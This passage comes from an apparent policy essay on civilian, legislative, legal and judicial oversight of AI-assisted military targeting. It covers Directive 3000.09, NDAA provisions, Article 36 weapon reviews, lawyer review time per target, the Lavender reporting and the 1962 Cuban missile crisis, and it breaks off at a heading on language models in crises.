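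Civilians' right to be wrong does not mean that they will choose well. Before Minab, a civilian administration shortened the time for finalising targets, and a civilian defence secretary had cut the team that might have asked about the school. Stronger civilian control may not reduce such mistakes, but it makes someone whom voters or legislators can remove answerable for them.

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) studies Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as wartime leaders. They questioned their generals constantly, including on technical matters that Huntington would have left to officers. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", because both sides speak bluntly but only the civilian decides. In 1947 Ben-Gurion spent weeks interviewing the commanders of the Haganah, the main Jewish underground force in Palestine. He concluded that it was unprepared for an invasion by regular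 armies, which came the following year.

The usual objection is that such questioning turns into micromanagement, as when Lyndon Johnson picked bombing targets in Vietnam. Cohen replies that Johnson went over targets but rarely pressed his generals on whether their strategy could work. A leader who approved a thousand AI-generated targets one by one would repeat that mistake. Leaders could more usefully ask which options the software discarded, what would have to change for another plan to rank first, how old the records behind the targets are, and which analysts disagreed. If someone had asked in January 2026 how old the records were, the answer might have led to the Minab entry.

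Cohen's approach suits military AI best because it doesn't assume that the options under consideration are the right ones. But it depends on a leader with time and curiosity, and a state can't count on having one, so rules have to provide some of the oversight.

### Which decisions to reserve

A decision is a good candidate for civilians alone to make if it depends more on values than on expertise, is hard to reverse, and comes up rarely enough for a busy person to think about it. Going to war and using nuclear weapons qualify easily. So do a campaign's objectives and timetable, the conditions under which an automated defence may fire, and the level of expected civilian harm above which a strike needs a minister's approval. Most individual strikes don't qualify, because there are too many of them.

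American legislators largely agree that AI should not decide to launch nuclear weapons. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president who picked from a list of targets ranked by software would therefore comply with the bill, even though the software had shaped the decision.

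In 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send armed forces into operations abroad. A 2005 statute requires the government's request to state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. Members can approve or reject the request but cannot amend it, and they can withdraw their consent later. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must then ask for approval and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses.

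The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 lets a president begin hostilities in some circumstances and continue them for 60 days without authorisation, but requires a report to Congress within 48 hours. Presidents of both parties have disputed even those limits.

The German procedure also has weaknesses. Governing coalitions usually hold a majority, and the Bundestag has approved practically every request. Defenders say that governments ask only for what will pass, which is also a form of control. For AI, the larger problem is that the statute requires the Bundestag's consent when soldiers take part in an armed operation. The court has read that condition fairly broadly. In 2008 it held that the government should have sought consent for German crews on surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the 2003 Iraq War, although those crews dropped no bombs. But if forces already abroad switch to new targeting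 software, nothing in the statute clearly requires another vote. The Bundestag could close much of this gap by rejecting any request that does not name the AI systems that will help select targets.

### What to authorise in advance

Civilians have to decide on an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes two reviews required by Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development begins, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again before forces use it in operations.

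Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but not to control it manually. Once deployed, the weapon may operate by itself.

Under the directive, any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the reviews if there is an "urgent military need". The case for this is reasonable, since a force under attack by a new kind of drone may need a countermeasure within weeks. But neither the review nor the waiver is an outside check, because the deputy secretary works for the same department as the people who want the weapon. So do the under secretaries, although they are civilians confirmed by the Senate.

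The reviews also do not cover the kind of system involved at Minab. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, and software that recommends targets to a person may not count as a weapon. Whether a system is reviewed therefore depends largely on definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing ones need an update. An update that covered only what a weapon does after launch would still leave out software that recommends targets.

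Because the directive is department policy, a president can have it rewritten without asking Congress. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that he also used the memorandum to tell the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The deadline passed in early September, and it is not publicly clear whether the department has issued a new version.

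### What to report, and what follows if no report comes

Congress has dealt with the directive mainly by adding a reporting requirement to its annual defence policy act, the National Defense Authorization Act, in each of three years. The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, although the department can add a classified annex.

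The thirty days allowed for notifying the committees is a long time in a modern air campaign. If the deputy secretary had waived the reviews for a new weapon on the day the war with Iran began, US forces could have used it on the first thousand targets, and for four more weeks, before the committees had to hear of the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues also see a gap in the act because it requires no new notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They suggest requiring an update whenever the department extends a waiver, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

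Even when Congress asks for a report, it may not learn for months whether work has begun. The fiscal 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, but not to announce that it had done so. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could not tell from public sources whether the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing, an example of how much oversight can depend on one interested member.

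Feaver's model suggests that reporting duties will have little effect if ignoring them has no consequences. Legislators' remedies range from a letter or a hearing to withholding money. The Senate's draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 would withhold money in a modest way, by limiting travel funds until the defence secretary delivers reports on how the department buys software (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). A travel limit can be useful because it inconveniences officials without taking anything from troops.

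Congress can also refuse to pay for a war. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the administration asked for $67 billion in extra funding for operations related to Iran, and by mid-November Congress had not granted it. Withholding money is a legislature's strongest power, but it is poorly suited to correcting a single targeting tool.

A better remedy would be to amend Section 1061 so that a waiver lapses on the 31st day unless the committees have received the notice. The department would then have to report on time to keep the waiver, much as a German government needs the Bundestag's approval to continue an emergency deployment. A clerical error could take a weapon away from troops in combat, but Congress could largely address this by letting the defence secretary extend the waiver once, for a few days, with a signed explanation.

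### Enacted law and proposals

The 2026 proposals would do more than require reporting. The table shows their status at the end of November 2026 and whether they would cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Covers target-recommending software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Department policy; update ordered | Two senior reviews of autonomous weapons | Generally no |
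| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | Law | Notice of waivers within 30 days | No |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | Law | Assessment of major AI systems by January 2028 | Yes, if it has at least 500 users a year |
| Fiscal 2027 bill, House text | Passed the House | New autonomy policy within a year, with procedures to identify responsible commanders | In part |
| Fiscal 2027 bill, Senate text | Approved in committee | Human judgment, records, testing; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | In part |
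| AI Guardrails Act | Introduced | Human authorisation for lethal strikes by autonomous systems | Probably not |
| HALO Act | Introduced | Accountable commander, records, two reviews | Uncertain |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Introduced | Senior approval and advance notice to Congress | Yes |

Three Democratic senators introduced the separate bills. According to MeriTalk, Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would bar AI from authorising a nuclear launch and bar autonomous systems from carrying out a lethal strike without human authorisation. The Minab strike would have complied with the second prohibition, because people approved it.

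Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. It would require records of the target data, the decision logic and the operators' actions. It would also write the directive's two reviews into law and repeat them whenever the algorithms, missions or target sets change materially, which matters for software that developers update often. But its requirements apply to weapon systems, and like the directive it exempts most semi-autonomous weapons from the advance reviews. The bill might not cover a platform such as Maven. It also says only that tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation, which is probably the most important test for decision support.

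Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* fits the problem better. It classifies any AI that supports lethal targeting, including by recommending targets, as "high-consequence." An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman would have to certify in writing that testing, legal review, record-keeping and monitoring plans were in place. The department would have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. But the notice requirement applies to the first deployment of a *category* of application, so once the department had told Congress about target recommendation in general, it could argue that a new model doing the same job needed no further notice.

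None of these bills is likely to pass alone, so the annual defence act matters more. The Senate committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9. The Arms Control Association reports that the AI text largely follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The text would write the directive's review process into law, require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and create a repository of failures and near misses. But the Pentagon office that would test the systems faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, and the text does not directly address waivers.

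The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The bill leaves the details to the department, which would have a year to rewrite its policy. The new policy would include procedures to identify who authorised, supervised and could end each use of force.

The case for the House approach is that a statute can become outdated within a year or two and is hard to change. Basumallik and colleagues suggest having the statute expire one or two years after enactment, which would force Congress to revisit the rules. That seems better than leaving the standard to the department, since the June memorandum showed how quickly a president can order a policy rewritten.

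The full Senate never passed its version, because Democrats objected to the overall spending level and the war with Iran. Staff began merging the two texts in September, and Legal 500 expected no floor vote before December. On 28 November, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) described the final version as still under negotiation. Any of the AI provisions could change or disappear before enactment. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

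### What legislators can see

Even a well-drafted law depends on legislators understanding what the department tells them. *The Double Black Box* is named for two obstacles that compound each other. Classification keeps most people from seeing a programme, and the model inside it may be too opaque for those who do see it to explain its results. According to the Miller Center's excerpt, the office of the director of national intelligence once misinformed the court that supervised the National Security Agency's surveillance tools because it misunderstood how they worked, even though they were simpler than a large neural network.

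The officials who brief Congress may not be able to answer its questions about military AI. Some officials, including senior ones, freely told staff of a US commission on AI and national security that they did not understand basic AI concepts. In a congressional audit of ten military AI projects, three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

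Legislators can try to bypass the department by asking the contractor directly, but this has become harder. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* carries a notice that Trump directed federal contractors to inform the White House of congressional requests for information about their government work, and to coordinate with it on those requests. A company that wants more contracts has a reason to comply, so if a committee asks Palantir how Maven handles old records, the White House may see the answer first.

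The reports that Congress requires are an important source of information, and the Pentagon has begun to write some of them with AI. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) covers remarks by Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who encourages staff to use its internal platform, GenAI.mil. In its account of that coverage, *Пентагон требует от своих сотрудников использовать ИИ для подготовки 1400 отчетов*, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал gives his example of a legally required report that used to take about 200 hours of staff time and can now take five. An employee uploads the source documents, and the AI writes a draft.

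There is a fair case for faster drafting. The department sent Congress about 500 reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, many of them formulaic and little read. If drafting time fell as much for every report as in Michael's example, which is unlikely, the department would save 195 hours on each of 1,400 reports. That is 273,000 hours a year, or roughly the work of 140 full-time staff. Faster drafting could also get more reports to Congress on time, and late ones are of little use.

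The danger is that legislators will rely on the department's software for reports about that same software. A draft that accurately reflects the uploaded files can still mislead if the files are incomplete. An AI-written report on the accuracy of target records would have missed the analyst's 2019 note about Minab unless someone knew to upload it. Some of those 200 hours presumably went on telephone calls to other offices, which is how a person writing a report finds out that two databases disagree. If the same model supports an operation and drafts the report on it, the same errors may appear in both. Neither account of Michael's remarks describes a report that misled Congress, so for now the danger is an inference from how the drafting works.

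Congress could allow AI to draft reports of routine figures but set stricter terms for reports on waivers, civilian deaths and system failures. For those, a named official would certify that a person had checked the draft against the original records, and would list the records consulted and any that were unavailable. Committee staff with security clearances would compare a sample of the records with the text. These checks would take up some of the time that AI drafting saves, but they would apply to far fewer than 1,400 reports.

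Congress could also require fewer reports. One chamber's fiscal 2027 text would eliminate roughly 40 reporting requirements, according to Field. Repealing the requirement for a report that nobody reads saves all 200 hours, and the department could spend some of them checking the reports that committees do use.

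## Legal review before and after force is used

Congress can take years to pass a statute, but the law of armed conflict already applies to every strike. It gives lawyers a chance to correct an armed force when a state acquires a weapon, when a commander prepares an attack, and after the damage is done. A cruise missile is a lawful weapon, so a review at acquisition could not have saved the school at Minab, but a review of the planned attack might have.

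### Reviewing the weapon

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If it would, the state must reject the weapon or restrict its use.

More than 170 states belong to the treaty, but fewer than 20 are known to review weapons, according to a 2019 estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The United States and Israel have not joined, but both conduct reviews. The US has done so since 1974 as a matter of policy, and denies that customary law (unwritten but binding law based on states' general practice) requires it. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) says the duty arguably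 applies to every state, because none may use an illegal weapon. The dispute matters because a defence secretary can change a policy more easily than a treaty obligation.

A former Army lawyer who conducted these reviews from 2016 to 2023 describes the American procedure in Just Security's *"Precision Strike Missiles" (PrSMs) in Iran War*. The office buying the weapon supplies a description, the intended use and the expected effects, with test results. The reviewer then asks three questions:

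- Does the weapon belong to a class that the law specifically prohibits, such as poison or blinding lasers?
- Would its intended use cause unnecessary suffering, compared with similar lawful weapons?
- Is it inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can aim it at a military target with reasonable assurance?

The reviewer can also recommend limits, such as not firing a missile into towns if it scatters metal pellets over a wide area. But the reviews are secret, and the former reviewer knows of weapons that reached the troops without a review. The lawyers reviewed those weapons once they found out.

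Software that recommends targets may never undergo legal review, because states define weapons differently. The ICRC guide quotes an Australian instruction that includes "targeting devices", while a definition proposed by a US working group covers only components that directly injure or damage. Under the narrower definition, a platform such as Maven could fall outside this review as well as those in Directive 3000.09. However, the guide says a review should also cover how forces use their weapons, including their operating procedures. A procedure for striking targets from a software-ranked list could therefore count as a method of warfare.

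AI makes the third question harder. A model's accuracy depends on how closely the battlefield resembles its training data, whereas a missile's depends on engineering that changes little between launches. Buchan says reviewers need not be engineers but must understand the test results, which is difficult if even the model's developers cannot explain it.

A model can also change after it passes legal review. The ICRC guide, written long before current AI, calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon that has passed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to updates, retraining and learning in the field, because the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers reviewed. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy, writing in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), ask whether Article 36 reviews can deal adequately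 with systems that adapt.

A full review of every update would be impractical if a developer released one each week. But skipping reviews of minor updates is risky, because an update can improve a model on average and still make it more dangerous to civilians. Suppose a new version cuts a model's overall error rate from 5% to 4%. The developer would report an improvement, even if the share of civilian trucks the model mistakes for missile launchers had tripled from 2% to 6%.

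As a workable compromise, the first review could set fixed tests, with a separate limit for each kind of error that could kill civilians. Engineers would run the tests on every update and return the model to the lawyers if it exceeded a limit. They would also return it if the force wanted to use it in a new region or against a new kind of target. A model that keeps learning in the field would need to be frozen between tests, because otherwise nobody would know which version had passed.

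### Advising on the attack

Article 82 of the same treaty requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser checks a planned attack against three main rules. *Distinction* means forces may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian buildings. *Proportionality* bans excessive civilian harm. *Precautions*, set out in Article 57, require planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. Planners must also call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

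Distinguishing civilians from combatants often depends on how ordinary behaviour is interpreted. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* notes that the 2021 Kabul strike killed people including an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. In November 2023 an Israeli missile near the Lebanese border killed a grandmother and three granddaughters who had also been handling water jugs. Software that learned from past strikes could repeat such a misreading for many operators at once.

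If several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires the commander to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Software can make that rule impossible to apply. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes in *The Triage Trap* how a system can filter out the alternatives and present one "best" target. A lawyer who sees only that target can't compare it with a safer one. Talbert would require the software to show competing hypotheses and alternative targets, and the person authorising a strike to state in one sentence why the target qualifies.

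In the US forces, a legal adviser cannot stop a strike. Hvylya's *The Ultimate Lawyer Is the Commander*, a secondhand account of how Central Command selects targets, says that lawyers review the selections and advise the commander, who then decides and bears the legal responsibility. This arrangement makes sense because a veto would let a lawyer make military decisions without answering for the result.

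A US legal adviser still has some influence. The adviser can take the question to a more senior lawyer at a higher headquarters, or put an objection in writing, which makes it harder for the commander to claim ignorance later. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, warns that institutional obstacles keep lawyers in tactical units from guarding against misuse of the military.

Israel gives its military lawyers more formal power. The legal opinions of its military advocate general bind the army. But a binding opinion usually settles a rule or a category of targets, and someone else applies it to individual cases. The protection it gives depends on how carefully that person checks.

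American policy does not specify how careful the check must be. DiNapoli (2026), an Army judge advocate, points out in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for what the human does. The duty to take feasible precautions comes closer to a standard. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* suggests that using AI systems that propose targets very quickly may fall short of that duty. But what is feasible depends partly on the time available, and a commander controls much of the timetable.

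### How many lawyers a thousand targets need

Suppose two lawyers both work the same 12-hour shift (the numbers here are invented). If they take no breaks and do nothing else, they have 2 × 720 = 1,440 minutes between them.

| Targets in the shift | Lawyers | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 20 |

The last row shows the number of lawyers needed to give each target twenty minutes of review. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take 20,000 minutes, and 20,000 ÷ 720 = 27.8, so the command needs 28 lawyers. If software raises the number of targets and the command hires no more lawyers, they have less time to review each one, even though the rules haven't changed.

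In the real war with Iran, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Two lawyers on duty around the clock would have had 8.4 minutes for each target on an average day, and 2.9 minutes on the first day, when US forces hit 1,000. It is uncertain how much of this pace was due to AI. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* noted in March 2026 that it was unclear how, and to what extent, US forces were using Maven and similar tools.

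In 1.4 minutes, a lawyer can confirm that a file describes a military site and that estimated civilian deaths are below the limit. In 20 minutes, the lawyer could also ask when anyone last looked at the site, open the latest image and search a public map. The extra time helps little unless the lawyer can check sources outside the file. For example, a lawyer who spent 20 minutes rereading the Minab entry would still have found the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

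A command that cannot find 28 lawyers may sort the targets first, giving an isolated radar one minute of review and anything near homes or schools half an hour. This is sensible if the target files are right. At Minab the file did not show a school, so the site might well have gone into the fast queue.

Starting the review earlier is a better solution for fixed sites. At 20 minutes each, two lawyers can review 72 targets in a shift and 1,000 in 14 shifts. The pair in the example could have reviewed the whole list in the two weeks before the war and spent the first day only on whatever had changed. Mobile targets would still need lawyers at the time of the attack, but more lawyers would be free to review them.

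### What is known about Lavender

The best-known claim about rushed review concerns Lavender, the Israeli scoring system. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the reporting, Lavender scored every resident from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. Another system, "Where's Daddy", sent an alert when a suspect returned home.

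Some of the officers said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said commanders knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. In *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, the newsletter writer chorrocks argues that at this speed the human's presence was "ceremonial."

If both figures are right, 1,000 names would include about 100 mistakes, and one officer could approve the whole list in under six hours. Checking that the target was a man would catch a mistake only when the system had picked a woman. It would miss a male police officer or civil defence worker, or a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

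The army denies using any AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that +972 had exaggerated the role of these tools and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. The officers, however, described standing allowances of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant.

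Talbert calls the reporting politically contested, and outsiders can't settle the dispute because the officers are anonymous and the army has not published records showing how long reviews took. The two accounts may also be compatible, since an army can require an independent examination while its officers, under pressure to produce targets, reduce it to 20 seconds. Time stamps on the approvals and a sample of the evidence officers opened would show whether that happened.

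### The dismissal of the top US military lawyers

An adviser's influence also depends on how safe it is to give unwelcome advice. On 21 February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's top lawyer had already left, and according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), the admiral filling in for him kept the job, though some accounts report three dismissals.

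AP (2025) reported that Hegseth said he did not think the lawyers were "well-suited" to make recommendations when lawful orders are given. He also told reporters he wanted no "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports that he said on Fox News he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice." A legal adviser who must never obstruct an order cannot tell a commander that an attack is unlawful, though an elected administration can reasonably want senior advisers it trusts.

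Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military* notes that a federal statute forbids officers and employees of the Defense Department from interfering with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers. It is less clear whether a dismissal counts as interference. Former military lawyers responded to the firings by founding the Former JAGs Working Group, which has more than 30 members, according to the ABA Journal.

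Hegseth went further in March 2026. His memorandum, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), gave the services 45 days to review how they divide legal work between judge advocates and the civilian general counsels, and planned for any changes within six months. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that he complained of "bloated, duplicative" legal offices that pulled judge advocates away from commanders in the field. If the reform sent more lawyers to targeting staffs, it would ease the shortage in the staffing example. The memorandum also requires all recommendations to preserve the independence of the top military lawyers.

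Critics doubt that this is the aim. Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) quotes Sean Timmons, who believes the intent is to thin out the ranks considerably. It also reports that Hegseth wants to judge legal offices by whether they make the military more lethal. Under that standard, a lawyer who correctly stopped the strike on the Minab school would get no credit for it.

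The memorandum also does not mention weapons reviews, an omission that matters for AI. It assigns the law of armed conflict to the judge advocates, and acquisition and procurement to the general counsels. A weapons review applies the law of armed conflict to something the department is buying, so either office could claim it or leave it to the other. In May, after the 45 days had passed, Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel* observed that the department had made no results public.

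The administration has sent judge advocates to work as immigration judges and special prosecutors. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) puts the number at roughly 600, while *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) refers to dozens. Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on such assignments in June, and a Senate measure would require an investigation of them. The assignments are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's complaint that other duties keep military lawyers away from the fight.

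In July Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the senior lawyer to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced his retirement nearly a year early. He told Rutledge of ProPublica that he was leaving for family reasons, and there is no public evidence that anyone forced him out. Still, the remaining lawyers have seen several senior colleagues leave within 18 months, and they could conclude even without an explicit threat that objecting may hurt their careers.

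### Do lawyers license more force than they prevent?

Some scholars doubt that military lawyers restrain war much, even when their jobs are safe. In *Of War and Law* (2006), David Kennedy argues that the language of law can make violence easier to justify and carry out. Craig Jones's *The War Lawyers* (2020) examines how American and Israeli legal advisers helped make air strikes possible as well as limit them. A commander who hesitates over a strike may go ahead once a lawyer has called it proportionate, and those involved can later cite the lawyer's approval to defend it.

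Defenders of legal review partly concede this. The former Army reviewer says that review assures commanders their weapons are lawful and gives the department a ready answer if something goes wrong. Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that AI targeting similarly helps to exonerate the political choices behind long wars. An officer who has both can point to the software's high score and the lawyer's signature, even if neither the software nor the lawyer examined the evidence.

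But a lawyer who approves a strike can still make it less deadly, for example by accepting an attack on an office building only at night, when the staff are at home, or only with a smaller bomb. Counting vetoes or approvals would miss those changes. Hegseth's "roadblocks" remark is also modest evidence against the critics, because he would have had little reason to complain about lawyers who only approved things.

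Neither side can say how often legal advice changes a strike, because armed forces don't publish the figures. A force could settle much of the argument by recording how many targets its lawyers led commanders to drop, postpone or attack differently. If the number were zero over several thousand targets, the critics would have a strong case, at least about that force.

### Investigations and courts after a strike

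The third chance for correction comes after a strike, when a review can no longer help the people killed but can change later strikes. It usually begins with an investigation by the armed force that carried out the strike. Central Command's inquiry into Minab shows the difficulty with this, because the command that planned the strike also chose who would examine it.

Criminal prosecution is rare, partly because the most serious war crimes require intent or something close to it. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none, reasoning that an unintentional error was not a war crime.

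An officer who relied on a wrong database entry, or on a model that misread an image, would have a similar defence. The state may still have broken its duty to verify the target. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* asks what legal consequences should follow when the intelligence behind a strike proves wrong. With AI, an analyst, a contractor and a commander may each contribute to the error without any of them knowing enough to be guilty.

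Victims who want a court to examine the decision first need the records. The Diplomatic Insight's *How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap*, an opinion article about Minab, argues that the families have no legal way to obtain the AI's recommendations or the record of human review.

American judges also tend to stay out of such cases. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the links and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their case, *El-Shifa v. United States*, without deciding who was right, because it considered the justification for the attack a political question. This restraint is defensible because judges lack military training and secret intelligence, they work slowly, and voters cannot remove them for a mistake.

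Israel's Supreme Court has shown that a court can rule on military questions without commanding the army. In 2005 it banned a procedure in which soldiers used Palestinian civilians to call on wanted people to surrender. The army argued that the civilians volunteered and that the procedure saved lives. The court replied that people surrounded by soldiers can rarely refuse, and that an army may not put civilians at risk in this way.

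The following year the court ruled on targeted killing, the policy of killing suspected militants whom the army could not easily arrest. It rejected the government's argument that the matter was unsuitable for judges, and it set conditions on the policy rather than banning it. Before attacking a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities, the army must have thoroughly verified information about the suspect's identity and actions. It must arrest the suspect instead if that is feasible, weigh the harm to bystanders, and hold an independent investigation after any attack.

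Under this judgment, a 20-second glance to see whether a suspect flagged by Lavender is a man would hardly count as thorough verification. The government could reply that members of Hamas's armed wing are fighters rather than civilians, but an officer would still need to verify that a particular man belonged to it.

The court's record also supports part of the argument about deference. The court took almost five years to decide the petition on targeted killing, and the killings continued during that time. In March 2025 it unanimously rejected a petition to make the government let more humanitarian aid into Gaza.

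Courts are therefore better suited to reviewing a standing procedure than a single strike. A judge can rule that 20 seconds is too little time to check a target without deciding whether a building in Gaza held a militant on a certain night. Such a ruling would apply to every later target. But the petitioners would first have to prove that officers took 20 seconds. The army denies this and holds the records.

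## Diplomats and the reading of an adversary

A lawful strike can still start a larger war, because the law does not cover how the other side will interpret it. Diplomats are responsible for judging that. They have often lived in the adversary's capital and met the people who now have to respond, so they can judge what a threat or a troop movement means coming from that government. They can also ask the other government what it is doing, which surveillance cannot do, and they work with options short of force, such as a private assurance or a trade that lets both leaders claim success. A planner like COA-GPT, which scores terrain and losses, does not score any of these.

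### Thompson and Dobrynin in 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike. The people he consulted included Llewellyn Thompson, who had returned that summer from five years as ambassador in Moscow and knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, well. After six days of secret debate Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which gave both sides more time.

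On 26 October Khrushchev wrote privately that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a tougher message, which also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The same day Soviet officers in Cuba, acting without Moscow's permission, shot down an American plane with a missile and killed the pilot. Nobody in Washington knew that Moscow had not approved the attack, so Moscow seemed to be hardening its position.

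Kennedy doubted that he could get the missiles out of Cuba without giving up the ones in Turkey. Thompson disagreed. On the White House recordings, he argued that Khrushchev needed above all to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion, and that the first offer might still be open. Kennedy replied to the first letter with a promise not to invade. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert repeated the promise and added that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed within four or five months, provided Moscow kept that part secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day.

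Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later gave Thompson's understanding of Khrushchev much of the credit. The historian Sheldon Stern, who studied the recordings, considers that version misleading. On the tapes Kennedy presses for the Turkish trade while most of his advisers, including Thompson, argue against it, and the settlement included the trade. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet records, found that Khrushchev was already telling his colleagues they had to retreat when Dobrynin's report of the secret offer arrived. If they are right, Thompson had read Khrushchev correctly, and the offer made it easier for Khrushchev to carry out a retreat he had largely decided on.

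Accounts of the private meeting also conflict. Robert Kennedy's memoir denies that he made a deal over Turkey. Dobrynin's cable to Moscow describes one, and Theodore Sorensen, who edited the memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had removed the deal from the text.

So the Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence for the wisdom of one adviser than the popular version suggests. It is better evidence for the value of a private channel, since Kennedy was unwilling to trade away the missiles in Turkey publicly. But a private channel can also carry false information. In September, Dobrynin had assured Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union would put no offensive missiles in Cuba. He believed this because Moscow had not told him about them.

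### Language models as leaders in a crisis

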